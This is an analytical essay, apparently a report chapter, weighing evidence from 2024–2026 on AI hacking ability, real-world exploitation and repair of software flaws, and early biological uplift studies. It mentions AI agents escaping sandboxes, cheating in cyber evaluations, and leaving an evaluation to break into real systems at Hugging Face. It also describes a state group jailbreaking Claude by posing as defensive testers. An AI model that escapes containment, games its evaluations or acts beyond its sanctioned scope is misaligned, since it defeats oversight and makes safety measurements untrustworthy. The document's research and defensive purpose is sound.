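How much a developer could do with a brief lead depends partly on how well its AI can hack other people's computers. Hacking would be the most direct way to disable rival projects because it needs no factories or weapons, so tests of AI hacking are relevant to the means premise. They are also relevant to the offence premise, because anyone who later gets a similar AI could use it to attack.

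A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner doesn't want. An attacker has to find one and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to gain control. Taking over an organisation usually also means moving from the first computer through many others to reach the ones that matter. Defenders need to find flaws too, but they then have to repair them without breaking the program. An AI can be good at one of these skills and poor at another, so a single figure for hacking ability can mislead.

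### The first results, in 2024

In April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested GPT-4 agents on 15 publicly known flaws. The agents exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. Most of the flaws were in web software, which is far easier to exploit than a modern browser.

Cybench, a benchmark from the same year, consists of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden "flag". At first, the best models solved only tasks that human teams had solved within 11 minutes. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could solve essentially all the Cybench tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

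AI also began to find flaws that nobody knew about. In November 2024, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, before the affected code reached an official release. An AI system in a US government competition had found a different SQLite bug in August.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

That competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest, describes how teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the programs, so they knew how many there were to find. The table combines results from DARPA (2024) and *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, a US health research agency that supported the contest.

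| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Share of the found flaws that teams repaired | 68% | 80% |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws in the final, which would lower the rates to 77% found and 61% repaired. DARPA's written results describe the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but 43 is 68% of 63, not of 54.

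In the semifinal, the teams mostly failed because they couldn't find the flaws. They could usually repair the ones they found. A year later, the odds of finding a flaw were ten times as high, while the odds of repairing a found flaw had nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different programs.

The average repair took 45 minutes. DARPA puts the average cost of a successful task at about $152. A task could be triggering a flaw, repairing one or assessing a report about one. That figure counts each team's success separately, even when several teams found the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each distinct flaw they found, planted or real. This is still within the range of bug bounties, companies' rewards for reporting flaws, which run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

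Of the 18 real flaws, 12 were in Java programs and six were in C programs. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The teams wrote 11 repairs for real flaws, all in Java programs, according to the presentation. The sample is small, but repair may have been less reliable for flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA then offered the finalists a further $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

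### Taking over a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested break-ins, which the contest did not require, by building simulated networks for an AI to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The AI starts with access to the network, and a complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

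AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't complete a second network, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

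The improvement from three successes to six may reflect a small change in skill. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an AI would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and a 98.4% chance to finish six times in ten. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so two models of equal ability could easily score three and six.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output for Mythos 5.2, a later model, so an attempt that used all of them would cost between $800 and $4,000 before any discounts. At a success rate of six in ten, each takeover would cost roughly $1,300 to $6,700. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first developer trial, would cost $3,000. On these figures the AI isn't clearly cheaper than an expert, but an attacker could run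 a thousand copies of it, more than the number of experts they could hire.

### Triggering a flaw and exploiting it

*CyberGym* (2025) is a narrower test in which the AI gets a program's source code and a description of a past flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. It covers 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. When it appeared, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. A year later, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had adapted for security work scored 85.6% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Epoch AI thinks the test is now essentially saturated, partly because some descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw.

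Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program, whereas an exploit has to turn the crash into control. Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in its ability to develop exploits. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws the model had found in part of the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla has since repaired. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

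Epoch AI found much less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than searching a whole program for it. Curl, a data-transfer tool whose code many people and several AI scanners had already checked, provided a better test. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. But curl has unusually few flaws left to find, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary software.

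In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, which it had not trained specifically for security, was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a high-level goal.

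The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The scores come from the system card, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular is a company that tests AI models for offensive ability.

| Test | What the AI has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browser engines | 79% | 85% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 56% | 88% |
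| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into control of the program | 30% | 42% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws only | Exploit browser flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends | 12% | 39% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kind that confines AI agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
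| Irregular's evasion tasks | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, but OpenAI believes exposure to old flaws in training may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another published flaw it recalled. Its 39% score on recent flaws is a better estimate of what it can do with a flaw it has never seen. In that test, it also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

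Astra scored 42% on ExploitGym, but the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow full control. By that estimate, Astra exploited roughly two thirds of the flaws that do.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra two real targets in a laboratory, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supplied the source code, standard tools and a goal, let it run up to 64 sub-agents, and offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could run its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Astra gained higher privileges on the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

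Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both results can be right, because the two groups chose different targets and OpenAI allowed a very large effort. In one of Irregular's successful attacks, the browser's sandbox was off, so a complete attack would have needed a second flaw.

Irregular sorted its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, and neither Sol nor Astra solved any of the seven in the top "Elite" group. In the lower groups, predicted difficulty was a poor guide to how often the models succeeded. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones, and Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones. The Elite challenges do seem to be harder, because a model with a 39% chance of solving each one would fail all seven only about 3% of the time.

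Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. It reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic had also found Mythos 5.2 better at discovering flaws and less likely to escape its sandbox.

### Whether cyber ability jumped

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A seven-month jump is large, but far less than the years of progress at once that a discontinuous takeoff would involve.

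AISI's cyber time horizons seem to show a bigger break from the earlier trend. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, that it can complete 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, which would have grown to less than an hour by May 2026 at the February rate. Instead, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt.

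Converting that into months of progress would be a mistake, because there were only six tasks, AISI had timed few people on them, and they may happen to suit AI. AISI has also found that raising the token limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not be genuine.

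Exploitation in particular may have crossed a threshold. A browser exploit needs several parts to work together, so, as in the arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, steady improvement in each part could look like a leap from two working exploits to 181. The count of working exploits is still the metric that matters, since an attack that is 90% complete does no damage. But a defender who tracked only that count would have had almost no warning, while one who tracked partial progress, as ExploitBench does with a 16-step ladder, might have anticipated the jump.

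### Whether repair kept pace

Much less evidence exists on repair. Only one test in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and it tests whether an AI can write rules that detect intruders. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill the gap with a benchmark of 920 real flaws in 139 projects, where an AI has to find a flaw, trigger it and then repair it.

Repairs are harder to grade than exploits. An exploit either gives control or doesn't, but a repair can stop the known attack and still leave a way around it. The original *CyberGym* reports 18 cases in which a past repair had been incomplete, found while the benchmark was being built and run.

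The AI Cyber Challenge shows why the repair rate matters. Suppose an attacker and a defender both have tools as good as the finalists' combined systems, and the defender goes first. Of 63 flaws, the defender finds 54 and repairs 43, leaving 20. If both tools find exactly the same flaws, the attacker finds the 11 that the defender found but couldn't repair. If the attacker's successes are independent of the defender's, it finds about 17. If the defender had repaired everything it found, the attacker would find none in the first case and about eight in the second. Equal tools therefore protect software only if repair is nearly as reliable as discovery and the two sides find mostly the same flaws.

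Skill at exploitation helps defenders because an AI that exploits a suspected flaw shows that the flaw is real, which spares maintainers from checking false alarms. Both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare noticed that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms.

### What the tests leave out

AISI's networks have no defenders watching them, lack common security tools, and don't penalize the AI for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses, but its late-November list of updates included no results from such networks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on other simulated networks, likewise concludes that they can complete a fair share of realistic attacks but aren't yet reliable from start to finish.

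Astra avoided detection no more often than Sol, although it did better on every other test in the table. This flat result is the most relevant evidence about staying hidden. An AI with a 52% chance of getting past each of three independent obstacles would stay hidden through all three only 14% of the time. However, Irregular used few evasion tasks, and comparing two models can't show that the skill has stopped improving.

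Many of the tests also help the attacker by supplying source code, a description of the flaw, or a starting point inside the network. A rival laboratory's internal software would be unfamiliar and mostly secret. SRE-Bench suggests that missing source code is becoming less of an obstacle, since Astra solved 99% of the benchmark's challenges within four tries. But Astra still needed a copy of the program to study, which an outsider may not have.

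Other features of the tests make AI look weaker than it is. AISI's main suite uses a simple agent and a low token limit, and Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens. A state or a leading laboratory could use far more. Real defences can also be weaker than simulated ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cyber evaluation and broke into real systems at the company Hugging Face.

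### One target or all of them

As with time horizons, the same success rate is more useful to an attacker who needs one victim than to a project that has to stop every rival. If an AI takes over a network in 60% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it would almost certainly break into at least one of ten similar networks but would have only a 0.6% chance of taking over all ten with one attempt at each. Three attempts at each network would raise that chance to about 52%, though a failed attempt may warn the target, which can then disconnect its machines.

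The tests therefore support half of the offence premise. They show that powerful attacking ability exists, is growing within months, and is hard to avoid creating. The Decoder reports that AISI sees this ability as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, so any developer that builds a better coding agent will probably also make it better at hacking. Open models have so far followed within months, though AISI warns that they may not match the recent jumps as quickly. Tests without defenders can't establish the other half of the premise, which is that defenders couldn't stop the resulting attacks. Control of a company's network also does not amount to a catastrophe.

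The means premise gets less support. Sandbox Bench comes closest to a test of breaking into an AI laboratory, because OpenAI modelled its targets on parts of its own internal systems. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, nearly all through previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI doesn't rely on those parts for its security and surrounds them with further layers of protection. Rivals with AI that is almost as good can also search their own systems for flaws before anyone attacks. All these tests stop once the AI has gained control. A project that wanted to end its rivals' work would have to destroy their models and backups, or keep their chips out of use for years, and no published test measures whether an AI could do that.

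## Attacks, software flaws and repairs in the real world

Most tests of AI hacking leave out the people defending the target. Real-world records from 2026 include defenders and cover months when both sides could get capable AI, so they are the best evidence so far on offence dominance.

One repair can protect every copy of a program, which ought to favour defenders, but anyone who knows the flaw can attack a copy until its owner installs the repair. Publishing a repair can also help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

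### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

In a 2019 Oxford paper, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and software attacks, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They explained in *War on the Rocks* that better tools at first mostly help attackers find software flaws that defenders have missed. In the long run, they argued, defenders find every flaw that anyone could find and leave nothing to exploit.

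A small model shows how this depends on repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. Let r be the share of the flaws found by defenders for which owners install a repair in time. The attacker can then expect to hold

100 × p × (1 − r × p)

usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds (p) | All repairs installed | 80% installed | 40% installed |
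|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 70% | 21 | 31 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 60 |

The attacker's supply of usable flaws peaks when p equals 1 ÷ (2r). This peak is below 100% only if r is more than one half, so if owners install repairs for half of the flaws or fewer, better tools on both sides keep helping attackers. Even if owners install every repair, the defender gains the advantage only when p is high. When p is 99%, the attacker holds only one usable flaw on average, but still has a 63% chance of holding at least one, which may be enough.

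*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, argues that the later advantage for defenders assumes companies will invest in defence. If attackers invest and a company doesn't, the attackers gain, whatever the theory predicts when both sides invest equally.

The chance of a breach also depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders are faster, according to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), which models attackers who have to get past several defences before anyone detects them. For example, if an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each of ten defences unnoticed, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If faster tools raise that chance to 60%, about one in 165 succeeds, the same effect as six times as many attacks. Defenders can slow attackers down, for instance by requiring a person to approve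 risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

Writers also use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists, among others, the incentive to attack, how much each side has to spend and how much damage results. The offence premise requires catastrophic damage, which cheap attacks alone do not establish.

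### The flaw records of 2026

The main public register of software flaws is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026) from KIberblick, a German site on AI and security. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a forecast of roughly 66,000, already 46% above the original forecast.

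VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge in reported flaws to people searching for them with AI. Part of it comes from record-keeping, because GitHub and VulnCheck have both expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. The amount of software also keeps growing. To avoid low-quality submissions, Epoch AI counted only flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations. It still found a spike, and considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of it.

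VulnCheck also keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added 1,363 in 2026 up to mid-November, 54% more than the 884 it added in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). At an annual rate, the increase is about 78%. VulnCheck calls the catalogue's share of new records stable, but it fell from 1.8% in 2025 to about 1.4% in 2026. If the share had been 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400.

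The share has been falling for longer than that, from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and subtracting those from the November total gives the number for the months since July. The table's record counts for each part of 2026 are estimates based on the same sources.

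| Period | New records a month | Newly exploited a month | Exploited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 | 74 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | 5,900 | 83 | 1.4% |
| July to mid-November 2026 | 14,600 | 195 | 1.3% |

The share hardly changes between the last two rows, but the number of newly exploited flaws more than doubles. Most of the increase seems to have come after August. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges several catalogues, had counted only 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months. According to Zero Day Clock, a catalogue's dates show when somebody listed a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. A change in how VulnCheck looks for attacks could also explain part of the jump. For these reasons and others, Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other.

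Moody's found in October that organisations typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, Infosecurity Magazine reported. At 83 new exploited flaws a month, about 250 would be awaiting repair at any time. At 195 a month, there would be 585, and organisations would have to patch each one in less than six weeks to bring the total back to 250. The risk can therefore rise even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays constant, because defenders have to deal with a larger number of exploited flaws.

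### How quickly attackers use a flaw, and where

Estimates of attackers' speed differ widely because they measure different things. In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, quoted in Carrier Management (2026), says the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24. Both sources report a clear speed-up, but the 24-hour figure is not typical of all exploited flaws.

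The fastest attacks had not become more common by June. Attackers began using about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in the two previous years. The share that they used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. The median probably shortened because attackers started using some flaws sooner that would once have taken them many months to reach.

In some cases since then, attacks have begun very quickly. OpenEMR is free medical-records software that an estimated 100,000 providers use. On November 8, VulnCheck published a batch of its flaws and set up vulnerable copies as bait. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks began within 24 hours and that 12 internet addresses launched more than 1,000 of them over the next 23 days. In early December, the US government's list of exploited flaws still included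 none of these flaws, so official counts can miss widespread attacks.

Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck but see a similar rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the increase more to attackers quickly exploiting published flaws than to a flood of previously unknown ones. Google says AI may be helping attackers analyse patches and announcements. Anthropic also thinks a large fraction of real harm comes from published flaws that owners have patched on only some devices.

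Garrity matched 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help against VulnCheck's catalogue and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The evidence therefore doesn't fit a simple account in which AI finds secret flaws and criminals use them. A third of newly exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plugins. Those plugins are often poorly maintained, and we can learn little from them about how well an AI laboratory's defences would hold up.

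### Repairs and the Glasswing ledger

Companies that control their own software have fixed unusually large numbers of flaws. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Mozilla used AI to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox. Both companies can deliver updates to most users automatically.

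Repair has been much slower in open-source software, where the maintainers are often volunteers. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and tracks the results in a public ledger. By November 2, its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in early September. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

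The 4% figure is probably too low. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, as patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the ledger marks only 217 of those 629 as fixed. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report.

Many of the reports were also recent. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, of which maintainers had patched 97. Even if all 629 repairs had gone to flaws reported by then, maintainers would have repaired only 39% of them after more than five months. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports would raise this to about 55%, assuming they were as common among these reports as in the ledger overall. The true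 figure is almost certainly lower, since some repairs must have gone to later reports.

Many of the reported flaws may also not be real. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 candidates they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that check. Curl's maintainer rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had not yet judged the other nine. If the unchecked reports were real at the same rate as the curl reports already judged (6 of 25), only about 2,600 of all the reported flaws would be real, and maintainers would have patched 24% of them. Curl has unusually clean code, so the true patch rate for other projects is probably between 12% and 24%.

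Not every real flaw needs a quick repair, and a volunteer may sensibly leave a minor bug for later. In one analysis, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

Another of VulnCheck's criticisms seems mistaken. Findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. That may explain VulnCheck's tone, but it doesn't make its figures wrong.

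The ledger leaves out what Glasswing's partners fix in their own products, so it can't show how much the whole project has achieved. It also can't show how many owners have installed the patches. It is still good evidence of a bottleneck. Finding flaws now takes little human work, while checking and repairing them and installing the patches still take a lot. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the capacity of Anthropic's staff to validate findings as the limit. About 6,000 of 29,000 candidates had been reviewed.

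KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search and checks each finding thoroughly before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Teams in DARPA's contest also repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found, without waiting for a maintainer's approval. A high repair rate therefore seems achievable, but nobody has managed it for thousands of flaws in other people's software.

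So far, the backlog has done little visible damage. VulnCheck has traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers used only two. An unrepaired flaw is harmless while no attacker knows about it, but better AI makes it more likely that one will find it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027, the company will give maintainers 30 days, instead of 90, before it publishes serious flaws.

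The new deadline is a gamble. An earlier warning helps owners protect themselves if attackers would have found the flaw within 90 days anyway. But if attackers wouldn't have found it and the maintainer misses the deadline, Anthropic will have told attackers about an unpatched flaw. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that takes longer to repair, such as critical infrastructure, and tries to supply a patch with each report.

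### Attacks that used AI

Anthropic disclosed the best-documented AI-run hacking campaign in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

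Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude broke into only a few of the targets. It sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. This is unusually direct evidence that AI did the hacking, because Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, but the company published few technical details that outsiders could check.

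Evidence on the autumn of 2026 is broader but less direct. CyberScoop wrote on November 24 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to stronger ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

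Attacks can become much more common when they get cheaper, even if they are no harder to stop. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and each success earns a criminal $50,000, so an attempt earns $500 on average. Few criminals will bother if an attempt takes $1,000 of an expert's time, but if an AI can do it for $50, almost every organisation becomes worth attacking.

The most striking figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com. That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Officials and experts think many of the breaches involved AI, but a count of reports can't show that. One break-in at a company that stores data for many clients could also produce a report from each of them.

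Newsweek reported that the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Such attacks could be more serious than attacks on websites, because power and water systems are among the few targets through which hacking could kill many people. But a warning about targeting doesn't establish how often the attacks succeed or what damage they do.

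Attacks very likely increased in the autumn. British and Japanese agencies reported a rise at about the same time as VulnCheck's catalogue began to grow faster. AI is a plausible main cause because cheap and capable models had spread by then, and the British agency described the tools attackers used. How much of the increase would have happened without AI remains unknown.

### Frequent attacks and unstoppable ones

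Garrity concluded in July that the danger of AI-assisted flaw finding had been overhyped, and that giving defenders advanced models was more likely to help them than to help attackers. The conclusion was reasonable given the data for the first half of the year, but the autumn figures weaken it, because exploitation seems to have more than doubled after defenders gained access to strong AI. For now, software as a whole looks closer to the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where growing effort on both sides favours attackers. Open-source repair rates suggest it could stay there for some time.

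The NCSC's finding supports the opposite conclusion for any organisation that protects itself well. To cancel out an eightfold rise in attacks, an organisation has to stop seven of every eight that would once have got through. If good practice stops 95% of them, the organisation will suffer fewer successful attacks than before, while one that changes nothing will suffer eight times as many. On these numbers, AI mostly widens the gap between careful and careless organisations.

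There are two reasons to be cautious about that finding. The NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about, and the most skilful attackers are the most likely to have escaped its notice. A small hospital with one technician also has difficulty keeping up good practice, so it may be unable to prevent attacks that good practice would stop.

Still, the offence premise requires much more than frequent and costly attacks, and nothing on record in 2026 comes close to a catastrophe that defenders can't stop. Most known attacks used familiar methods on systems that lacked available protections, and victims can usually restore a damaged system from backups. A flaw in a component that nearly all systems share would be more dangerous, because owners everywhere would have to replace that component at once. This is why governments were worried by the cryptographic weaknesses AI found that autumn.

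The evidence therefore supports a weak version of the premise, that AI lowers the cost of attacks faster than most defenders can adapt. It gives little support to the strong version that the case for a decisive act requires. Better repairs and faster installation would reduce the harm, and many companies, maintainers and governments can work on these separately. Stopping rival AI projects would not patch the flaws that attackers already exploit or recall the open models they use to do so.

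## Biological uplift studies

Supporters of the offence premise often use biology as their main example for two reasons. Deaths in a pandemic can't be reversed, whereas victims of a cyberattack can often restore their systems from backups. A pathogen that passes between people also spreads with no further effort from the attacker, while vaccines and treatments take months to develop.

If infections double every d days, ten infections become 10 × 2^(t ÷ d) after t days. With a doubling time of five days, there are about 10 million after 100 days, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation. With a doubling time of ten days, there are only about 10,000 after 100 days, so slowing the spread gives defenders much more time.

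Attack also looks much cheaper than defence. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, cite an estimate that a university laboratory could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine can cost over $1 billion. But the $100,000 is a marginal cost, so it excludes the laboratory and its staff's years of training.

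Lack of skill seems to have been a large part of why terrorists have rarely killed people with biological weapons. Over 50 years, 36 of about 210,000 recorded terrorist attacks used a biological weapon, and those 36 killed an average of 0.25 people each. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and recruits, but its attempts with botulinum toxin failed because it did not understand the bacterium. Uplift studies test whether AI can supply that skill.

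An attacker would have to plan, obtain materials, succeed at laboratory work and release the result, and a failure at any stage ends the attempt. Most studies cover one or two of these stages. They usually report uplift as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. A ratio alone can mislead, since increases from 1% to 4% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold.

### Planning studies with the models of 2023

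Mouton and colleagues organised 12 main teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write an attack plan. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biology and for operations, and the plan's viability score was the geometric mean of the two.

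Plans written with AI scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans written without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan scored high enough to be satisfactory. Teams with AI scored anywhere from 1.98 to 5.11, so a team's make-up mattered far more than its access to AI. One model refused many questions, so its users went back to ordinary search engines.

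OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4. Participants answered questions on five stages of creating a threat, from choosing an agent to releasing it, and typically took about three hours. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

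The experts, unlike the students, had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may explain why AI appeared to help them more. OpenAI also warned that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies had too many limitations to be treated as definitive. The studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are so old.

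### Tests of knowledge

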